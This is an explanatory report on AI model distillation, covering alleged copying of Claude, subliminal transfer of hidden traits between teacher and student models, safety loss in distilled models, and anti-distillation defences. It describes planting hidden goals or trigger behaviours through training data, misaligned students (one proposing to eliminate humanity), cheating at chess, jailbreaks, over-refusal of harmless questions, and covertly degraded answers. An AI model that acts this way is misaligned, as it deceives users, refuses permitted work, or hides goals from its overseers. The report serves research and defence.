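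Several examples come from published research. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training small Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem. They then trained a smaller model on those plans so that it could organise such work.

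Some of the researchers have described the work themselves, so it is hard to dismiss reports of Chinese companies learning from American models as groundless. But openly published experiments with GPT-4o provide little evidence about the secret campaigns, and they don't confirm Anthropic's counts, the fraudulent accounts or the use of Claude's answers in any commercial model.

The government documents also indicate a more limited role for Beijing than some American statements suggest. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use, especially in manufacturing, but AsiaOne reports that the documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

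### How much data the campaigns could have supplied

In Interconnects, Lambert estimated the size of the February campaigns by assuming that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. He compared them with the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open American model he helped develop. That data came to about 20 billion tokens, and he thought a set ten times larger would be reasonable.

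The result depends almost entirely on the assumed length of each exchange, because Anthropic didn't publish token counts. The next table applies several lengths to the 16.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax. The second row uses the average length of the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train the models distilled from R1.

| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning data |
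|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 billion | 0.8 times |
| 5,400 | 89 billion | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 164 billion | 8 times |
| 25,000 | 410 billion | 20 times |

At Lambert's assumed lengths, Alibaba's exchanges would add another 288 to 720 billion tokens. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" seems closer to the first row, though it is probably too vague to support a calculation.

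Not all of these tokens would become training data. A developer may have a model read and rewrite a lot of material to get a little good text, which Lambert considers the most common use of such models. In agentic work, each new request may also repeat much of what came before.

Lambert thought that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect and guessed that a small team had collected them without most of the company knowing. If DeepSeek had used all of them to grade answers, with 16 attempts per problem, they would have covered only about 9,400 problems.

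A thousand traces were enough to improve s1, but that model had little previous training on reasoning traces, whereas DeepSeek already had its own method for producing reasoning data. Copied examples help more in a new field, which could explain why the larger campaigns concentrated on agentic coding, where Lambert considered Claude unusually strong at the time.

### How much distillation explains

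The strongest claim about the effect comes from an American official, who told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and AsiaOne doesn't report measurements from either side.

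Independent American analysts are closer to the second view. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation. But she thought it was probably not the only or even the main reason Chinese developers could follow American ones so quickly. Distillation mainly supplies training data, and a developer still needs algorithms, chips and skilled engineers. Lambert also doubted that distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

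The companies may distil other models because they need data. *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026) draws on visits to most of China's leading laboratories, including the three that Anthropic named in February. American developers can buy expert-written examples from specialised suppliers, but Xu found no comparable industry in China, and one team there said the local suppliers it had tried were not good enough to be useful. In Xu's account, distillation is a shortcut for independent companies, while laboratories inside large technology groups can use data from the rest of the business.

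Xu's article appeared on 16 June, eight days before Reuters reported the accusation against Alibaba. If Anthropic is right, its largest known case involved one of the technology groups that Xu expected to need distillation least, though Xu had allowed that such groups might distil too. A shortage of data could still explain why Alibaba would distil, because the records of an online shopping business contain few examples of an agent repairing software. Xu expected cutting off the supply of data to set some companies back only temporarily, since Chinese suppliers could learn to produce it themselves.

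Lambert gives a shortage of chips as another reason. Generating training data takes a lot of computing power. Olmo 3's developers spent millions of GPU hours on synthetic data, much of it on a government supercomputer. A Chinese laboratory with money but too few chips can instead pay for Claude's answers, in effect using computers it doesn't own.

The think tank SCSP tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to roughly 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. These figures are approximate readings from a chart. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't show what caused it, so the measurements don't settle how much copying matters.

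The timing does not fit well with the claim that the reported campaigns were the main cause of the narrowing gap. Most of the narrowing happened before late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the campaigns, and the gap then widened during a year in which they say several campaigns were under way. Earlier copying could have contributed, since ChatGPT conversations were already circulating as training data in 2023. American developers also kept improving their models, so the gap might have widened further without distillation. Data collected in late 2025 may have helped only models released in 2026. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 scored 158 and Claude Fable 5 scored 163.

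## What else passes from teacher to student

A student can learn things from its teacher that appear nowhere in the teacher's answers. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the replies that contained nothing but numbers and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on them. When asked for its favourite animal, this student chose owls more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that hadn't been told it loved owls chose them 12% of the time, so the preference didn't come simply from training on numbers.

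Students also became misaligned when trained on filtered numbers, code or reasoning traces from a misaligned teacher. One student proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

The effect usually disappears when the teacher and student come from different base models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original study, recounts that a Qwen student did not pick up GPT-4.1's liking for owls. In the paper's own test, a Qwen teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated requests. A Qwen student trained on those answers got much better at counting letters, but a student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it should also have improved if the answers had contained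 readable hints about counting.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random parameters as the teacher and trained only on images of noise, matching only the teacher's three extra outputs. It still classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

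A theorem from the original study explains why this can happen. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write its core as

s ∝ JᵀJt

Here t is the change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and s is the student's first small training step. J is a table of how strongly each visible output responds to each parameter at the shared starting point. Multiplying the two changes together gives

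t·s ∝ |Jt|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change. The step points partly in the direction of that change whenever the change affects the visible outputs at all.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. Its visible output is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Training the teacher to like owls raises a by 1, which also raises the visible output by 1. A student with the same starting values then trains to match that output. Both parameters affect the output equally, so training raises each by 0.5, and the student's liking for owls rises half as much as the teacher's. In a network with a different starting point, the same parameters have different effects. If that network's liking for owls were a − b, the same training would leave the liking unchanged.

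The theorem covers only one small step, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's steps kept pointing slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The alignment was positive on 78% of steps and averaged 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When they removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the three extra outputs just as well.

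What passes to the student also depends on the choice of inputs and outputs. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that noise transfers more than real pictures because it exercises every part of the network, and that more extra outputs increase transfer. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students only on its outputs for handwritten digits. A very small fully connected student made the clothing error 41% as often as its teacher, while convolutional students hardly ever made it.

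A company that copies a rival usually starts from its own pretrained model or an open one, so it should inherit few of the rival's hidden traits, though it can still inherit anything that shows in the text. Companies that distil their own models run a greater risk, because their teachers and students often share a base. Examples include DeepSeek's merged specialists and the version of R1 trained from a fresh copy of V3-Base on an earlier version's solutions. A smaller student that starts from random parameters doesn't carry this risk. Developers who fine-tune an open model on someone else's data may also be exposed if the data came from a version of the same model. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that someone could plant a hidden goal this way.

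The shared-base rule has one known exception. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to select examples from an existing set of answer pairs, each with one answer marked as better. The method favours pairs where telling a model to adopt a trait strengthens its preference for the marked answer. Training on the selected pairs gave the trait to four unrelated models as well. Here the trait passes through the choice of examples, so no teacher with the trait has to write them.

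### Explanations and limits

An instruction such as "you love cats" shifts a model's internal values in a fairly constant direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) measured this direction in teachers and found that students learned a similar one. Adding it to an untrained model made the model favour the animal without any instruction. Removing it from the teacher while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all transfer. The directions also predicted which traits would pass. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction didn't change the model's stated preference, and students didn't acquire the preference either. Adding a model's own direction helped it predict numbers it had written with the trait. But adding OLMo's own direction to OLMo, another open model, made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, which fits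 the failure of traits to pass between different base models.

Students may pick up a teacher's topic more than its attitude toward that topic. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers instructed to hate cats. These students named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, nearly as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). But the result depended on the trait. Students of teachers that hated crimson named it as their favourite colour only 3% of the time, compared with 65% when the teacher loved it.

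*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to the effect's practical importance. To save computing resources, LoRA fine-tuning leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a number called the rank. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the text placed before each question. At rank 32, replacing Qwen's standard introduction with ChatGPT's during testing reduced the figure from 50.4% to 19.9%.

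Blank and colleagues likewise found the effect in language models only with LoRA. But LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in the digit classifier, where all parameters were trained. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether the GPT-4.1 results depend on LoRA.

Within these limits, a teacher can pass on more than simple preferences to a student. The table shows three experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, all using LoRA and a shared Qwen base.

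| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated requests | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% (untrained model) |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 90,000 number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% (prompts with men's names) |
| Cheats in a chess game | 100,000 number sequences | nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% (untrained model) |

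The French and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its chosen numbers. With the numbers alone, the French habit passed to the student only after the researchers increased the data fiftyfold, and it peaked at 17.0%. In another experiment, the teacher learned an arbitrary mathematical function, and its students trained on unrelated text. The student given the teacher's probabilities learned part of the function, but the one given only the text learned just the answer format. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports a similar difference for teachers that refuse requests when a trigger appears. An interface that returns only text therefore makes hidden transfer harder but not impossible.

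On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, doesn't prevent transfer either. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, gave students harmless prompts and a misaligned teacher. The students became more misaligned than students fine-tuned on the teacher's own answers. An aligned teacher could also reverse the misalignment. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that some traits pass even through a judge model's scores, though not reliably.

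Checking the training data is a weak defence. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher paraphrase text and kept only the faithful paraphrases. Training on them raised the student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference transferred even when the text contradicted it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight new tasks and presents a method that detects and blocks it without harming the student's performance. An earlier defence, which holds the student close to its original behaviour early in training, worked in small language models but did little for the digit classifier, where Kitkana and Arora found that accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%.

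### Whether safeguards survive

If a student can inherit bad behaviour, it might also inherit good behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. But Anthropic says unauthorised copies "lack necessary safeguards", and there are good reasons to expect some loss. Someone collecting programming data from a model has no reason to collect its refusals. Filters that screen requests on the provider's servers aren't part of the model, so a student can't learn them. Training can also weaken safeguards the student already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests.

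DeepSeek's R1 students offer the most direct evidence, because anyone can compare them with the models they started from. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models against attempts to get harmful answers. The R1 students consistently did worse than their base models and were among the three weakest families. In Chinese tests, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found smaller, more mixed changes. The students were about 2% less accurate at identifying risky content but gave somewhat fewer harmful replies. Further safety training cut harmful replies to 1.55%, compared with 5.58% for the base models.

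That improvement suggests that much of the loss comes from what the developer does after distillation. DeepSeek released its students after fine-tuning alone, whereas R1 also went through reinforcement learning that partly covered general requests. The students may also have learned a superficial form of refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that one R1 student's decision to refuse depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decision developed more gradually.

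To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers need to compare it with other training. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled models with ordinary chat models and with models trained to reason in other ways. On harmless prompts, distillation changed the level of toxic language from the chat models' level less than the other reasoning training did. In one privacy test, the distilled models leaked information 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the chat models. But they also refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, up from 0.5%.

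Even deliberate attempts to distil safety can fail. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained three models on a safe teacher's refusals, which made the models easier to manipulate. When the researchers used only simple refusals, two of the three became safer than before training, so the choice of examples mattered as much as the teacher's own safety. All three also got worse at mathematics.

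Official evaluations of Chinese models test finished products, so they can't show what distillation contributed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable than American ones to hijacking and jailbreaking, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. Hijacking means taking control of an agent with instructions hidden in material it reads, and jailbreaking means getting around a model's refusals with specially written prompts. CAISI had mixed findings on the safeguards of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. The model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but it appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open models.

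Among the companies Anthropic accuses, more alleged copying doesn't consistently go with weaker resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to MiniMax than to DeepSeek, yet TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Are Rising Fast. Should You Trust Them?* reports that MiniMax M2 resisted jailbreaks better than OpenAI's model did in a test by the vendor Holistic AI. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that a three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. These are different tests of a few models, but they suggest that each developer's own safety work matters a great deal. Anthropic's claim is plausible as a warning about what copying leaves out, but too strong as a statement about every model whose developer has copied another.

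Distillation can also remove restrictions that Chinese developers want. One of DeepSeek's open models said there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but a model distilled from it said evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", according to Albergotti (2026) in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

### Unlearning before distillation

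Developers can also use distillation to keep chosen knowledge or abilities from passing to the student. Unlearning trains a model to stop showing certain knowledge or abilities, but it usually hides them instead of removing them, and a little fine-tuning brings them back. Lee, Foote and colleagues found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that they are much harder to restore in a new student trained on the unlearned model's outputs.

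Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then made it unlearn Korean. They used its outputs to train a randomly initialized student. The student learned English from the teacher's predictions, but those for Korean text were no longer useful. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the student learned it much more slowly than the teacher, and in some tests nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. A similar experiment removed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

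Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it through distillation. They call this method UNDO. The student's starting parameters are

θ = (1 − α)θᵤ + αβN

where θᵤ are the unlearned model's parameters, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α controls how much of the old model to replace. A higher α makes the unwanted ability harder to restore but requires more training to repair the rest. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% of the computing power. It also made unlearning more robust on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The result still depends on the first step, though. One unlearning method had already damaged the teacher's addition and subtraction, and distilling that teacher gave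 weaker protection.

The student's starting point also matters. Lee and colleagues took the original bilingual model and trained it to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean. The match was almost perfect, but the bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly because the knowledge remained in its parameters. Similarly, if a copier starts from a pretrained model that already has a dangerous ability, training that model on the answers of a teacher without the ability may hide the ability but probably won't remove it.

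## Altering answers so that students learn less from them

The simplest way for a provider to make its answers less useful for training a copy is to withhold the reasoning trace, which teaches a student model far more than the final answer does. OpenAI has shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning since it released o1 in 2024. By 2025, Google and Anthropic also hid the full traces or replaced them with shorter summaries, according to *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

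Honest users who see only a summary can't check the model's work. If the model makes a wrong assumption halfway through a calculation, the summary may not show it. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), summaries can also stop a model from revealing passwords or access keys it has memorised, which is a benefit unrelated to copying.

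A student model can still learn a lot from what remains visible. Allouah and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning text from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, the Llama model scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on only questions and final answers, and 52% to 55% after training on the reasoning text. On MATH, which contains harder competition problems, it scored 11% after training on final answers alone and 12% to 16% after training on the reasoning text.

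Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand summaries into full solutions that didn't need to match the hidden reasoning. A student trained on the expanded solutions did worse at first than one trained on the original traces, but after reinforcement learning the two scored about the same on hard mathematics problems. This also held for summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The students had only 3 billion parameters, and the researchers tested only mathematics.

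Providers can go further and return only the final answer. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a smaller Qwen student. The student's score on MATH-500 fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, while its programming score rose slightly, perhaps because a finished program already shows how the solution works. The paper also reports that the teacher's own mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. But hiding the working in a finished solution shouldn't change its answer, so the step that removed the working probably lost or damaged many correct answers. If so, this would have harmed the student too, and the experiment overstates both the protection and the teacher's loss of accuracy.

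### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reasoning trace visible but changes how the model chooses its tokens. A language model normally samples each token according to the probabilities it has computed. This method shifts those probabilities towards tokens that would make a student model worse if it trained on them.

The provider doesn't know what student the copier will use, so it picks a small stand-in model. The method then works as follows:

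1. The provider measures the stand-in's loss on the tasks it wants to protect, such as mathematics problems.
2. It calculates g, the direction in which a change to the stand-in's parameters raises that loss fastest. It saves a second copy of the stand-in, moved a tiny distance ε in this direction, which is slightly worse at the tasks.
3. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies of the stand-in calculate a log-probability for every candidate.
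4. The provider turns the difference between the two into a harm score for each candidate, adds it to the teacher's own score, and draws the next token from the result.

The harm score of a token x is

Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

where θ are the stand-in's parameters. If ε is 0.0001 and the shift raises a token's log-probability from −2.3000 to −2.2999, the score is +1. The teacher then chooses x with probability

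q(x) ∝ exp(log p_T(x)/τ + λΔ(x))

where p_T is the teacher's ordinary probability, τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

The provider could measure the harm directly by training the stand-in briefly on each candidate token and measuring its loss again. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would take 100,000 trial updates for every token written. The shortcut works because, for very small steps, the amount that training on a token raises the loss is proportional to the amount that a step towards higher loss raises that token's log-probability. If the worsened copy assigns a token a higher probability than the stand-in does, training on that token would make the stand-in worse. The provider therefore needs only two extra passes through a small model for each token written.

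Suppose the teacher is choosing among three tokens at a temperature of 1:

| Token | Harm score | Probability at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| B | +1 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

At λ = 0 the defence is off. At 0.5 the teacher's original choice is still the most likely token, but at 2 the teacher nearly always outputs the harmful token, whether or not it makes sense. The useful range of λ depends on the models because the harm scores depend on them.

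Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher, a Llama model as the student, and a Qwen model as a stand-in for the student. The teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly, but training on its traces made the student less accurate than it had been before. Raising the temperature, which makes every choice of token more random, could have the same effect on the student, but it cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

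Measuring only the accuracy of the teacher's final answers misses damage to the text that honest users would read, which the published examples show. With the teacher at 82% accuracy, a solution about saving for a wallet is easy to follow, apart from writing 1000 for 100 once and calling the saver "Stingy Betty". At about 71%, a solution about selling paintings starts by repeating the word "fiber" many times and stating that the model can't help with sales calculations, then gives the right answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem and proposes a method meant to keep the reasoning fluent.

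### Retraining the teacher or rewriting its traces

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) build the defence into the teacher in *DOGe*, short for defensive output generation. They retrain only the last layer, which produces the logits. In effect, the training minimises

L = L_task − λD

where L_task is the usual loss on correct solutions and D is the average KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and those of one or more stand-ins. Lowering L keeps the answers right while pushing the wording away from what a small model would expect. The second term applies only to the reasoning, not to the final answer.

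The retraining takes 100 steps, and the finished model runs as fast as before. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the researchers defended the 7-billion-parameter teacher that Savani and colleagues used.

| Test | Teacher | Llama student (1B) | Gemma student (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| Science questions | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
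| Common sense | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

The defensive training used only GSM8K problems, but its effect carried over to other subjects. The student columns are harder to interpret because the paper describes the comparison students inconsistently, once as trained by the undefended teacher and once as not trained at all. The defense's strength, λ, also needs careful tuning, since raising it to about three times its standard value brought both teacher and student scores close to zero. In a typical successful case, the teacher's reasoning contained many expressions of doubt and needless checks, while in a failure that the researchers call rare, it was meaningless text in mixed languages.

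In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each finished trace, without changing the teacher. A language model proposed instructions for the rewriter. They then trained stand-in students on the rewritten traces and used the fall in the students' accuracy to guide the next proposals. The best instructions brought students' accuracy below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a fall of up to 61.3%. The accuracy of the teacher's answers rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH.

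The teacher improved because the rewriter corrected its mistakes. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion. A company protecting its strongest model has no better model to correct its answers, so it shouldn't expect the same gain.

Allouah and colleagues found a more serious problem in the published GSM8K data. Rewriting had shortened the median trace from 240 words to 2, and 71.7% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. In that dataset, the method mostly deletes the reasoning, and honest users would learn more from an ordinary summary. This may also explain why paraphrasing the traces didn't help the copier in Ma and colleagues' tests, since there was little left to paraphrase.

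Changing the teacher's instructions takes less compute. One prompt in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) has the model discuss an unrelated subject, such as cooking or music theory, before dismissing it and solving the problem. Another tells it never to revisit a completed step. That would remove the checks and corrections that make a trace good training material, but readers may also find those checks and corrections useful.

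### Lossless sampling and multiple accounts

In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) try to avoid any loss for honest users by leaving the model's probabilities unchanged. They alter only the random numbers the provider uses to draw tokens, which affects only people who combine answers from several accounts.

"Lossless" here means that each answer to a single account has exactly the same probability as before, and that repeated answers to that account remain independent of one another. To achieve this, the provider sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many questions each account has asked in each group. The group and the count determine the random numbers used to generate the answer. If two accounts each ask their third question in the same group, they get the same random numbers and, if the questions are similar enough, similar answers.

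Suppose a problem has two good solutions, and the model gives each half the time. Ten accounts each asking once would normally collect both. With lossless sampling, all ten get the same solution, so someone copying the model pays for ten answers but gets only one distinct example. A customer with one account still has an even chance of getting either solution.

In the simplest case, K accounts all send the same T queries, so the student gets only T different examples instead of KT. The usual bound on the gap between its performance on training data and on new data is then proportional to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT), which makes the bound about seven times larger with 50 accounts.

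In the language tests, the teacher was a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems each student solved.

| Test and student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | Lossless sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| MATH, Llama 8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
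| Programming, Qwen 7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The students kept between 56% and 81% of their usual gain, so the defence made copying less efficient but didn't prevent it. The test also favoured the defence, because the copier's data contained ten wordings of every question, and someone who asks a broad range of questions will cause fewer repeats. The defence does nothing against a copier with one account, and a copier who works out how the provider groups questions could reduce its effect.

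The defence also depends on the provider grouping requests accurately. An image experiment with 50 accounts measured how far the student's pictures were from real ones (lower is better). The distance rose from 8.5 to 29.8 when the accounts shared all their random numbers and the provider grouped every request correctly, but only to 9.2 when they shared 70% of the numbers and the provider grouped 70% of requests correctly. Honest researchers who run the same questions from many accounts would also get less varied answers, so Diao and colleagues suggest giving them a separate form of access.

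### When the copier adapts

Most of these experiments assume that the copier trains on every answer equally. Allouah and colleagues instead treat copying as a game. The provider chooses how to alter its answers without moving them too far from the original model's, and the copier then chooses which of them to emphasise. If v is the value of an answer to the student, the copier's best response is to multiply the answer's weight by

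exp(ηv)

where η controls how selective the copier is. With η at 1, an answer with a value of 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a value of 0. The provider's best response to a fixed student has the opposite sign and makes valuable answers less likely. Antidistillation sampling approximates that response.

To estimate v, the researchers checked whether training on a trace would improve the student on a separate set of problems. A clear solution scored high, while one that broke down into repetitions of the word "raiding" scored low. They also tested their own defence, called product of experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with a stand-in's:

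q(x) ∝ p_T(x)^(1−γ) · p_S(x)^γ

Here p_S is the stand-in's probability and γ sets its influence. This makes the teacher write more like a weaker model, whereas DOGe makes it write less like one. Both can slow a student's learning, since the student learns little from text it could already predict and may learn bad patterns from needlessly strange text.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, useful traces emphasised | Generation time |
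|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling appears to lower the student's GSM8K score by 23 points, but the loss shrinks to 5 points when the copier gives more weight to useful traces. The teacher also loses 5 points and takes nearly three times as long to answer. This copier sent no extra queries and rewrote nothing, so a more determined one could probably do better. Discarding traces with long repetitions or characters from the wrong script helped the copier much less than weighting traces by usefulness.

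Reinforcement learning can also undo the damage. Javaheri and colleagues trained small Qwen students on traces with low, mild and high levels of antidistillation sampling, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% respectively. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on the low and mild levels almost caught up with one trained on unaltered traces, and did better than a model given reinforcement learning alone. These students apparently still made enough correct attempts for reinforcement learning to build on. The damage lasted only at the high level, where the teacher was hardly usable.

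Another weakness is that the provider has to retune the defence for each stand-in. When Allouah and colleagues replaced a 3-billion-parameter stand-in with a 1.5-billion one and kept the same λ, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%. Roughly halving λ restored it to 82%. Antidistillation sampling and DOGe both worked on students from different model families than their stand-ins, so a close match isn't essential. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) addresses the likely case in which the provider doesn't know the student model and copiers clean their data. It changes only small, influential parts of a trace, so that the changes are harder to find.

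### Secretly altering answers for suspected copiers

Providers could alter answers only for suspected copiers, so that most customers still get normal answers. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends this, according to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026). When a provider is highly confident that a request is part of malicious distillation, the agencies want it to change the response subtly without telling the user. Secrecy matters because a copier who notices the change can discard the answers or switch accounts. The agencies also say that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

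Jiang's measurements give some idea of how well subtle changes work. The study tested three kinds of change besides removing the reasoning, and the table shows the strongest version of each. The last column gives the relative fall in the teacher's mathematics score.

| Change to the answers | Student, MATH-500 | Student, programming | Student, chat (out of 10) | Teacher's loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
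| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | none |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.9% |
| 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 23.5% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13.0% |

Deliberate errors hurt the people reading the answers much more than they hurt the student model trained on them. But the student was already capable, and Jiang's results don't include its scores before training, so it may have had little to learn from this teacher. Jiang also tested only one pair of models, both from the Qwen family. A provider could alter more than 30% of the answers it sends a suspected copier, but the changes would then be easier to notice.

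Even an accurate detector could flag many honest customers, because copiers are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts belong to copiers, and the detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging one honest account in 1,000. It would flag 99 copiers and about 1,000 honest customers, so about ten of every eleven customers receiving altered answers would be honest. If the provider required stronger evidence, it would flag fewer honest customers but miss more copiers.

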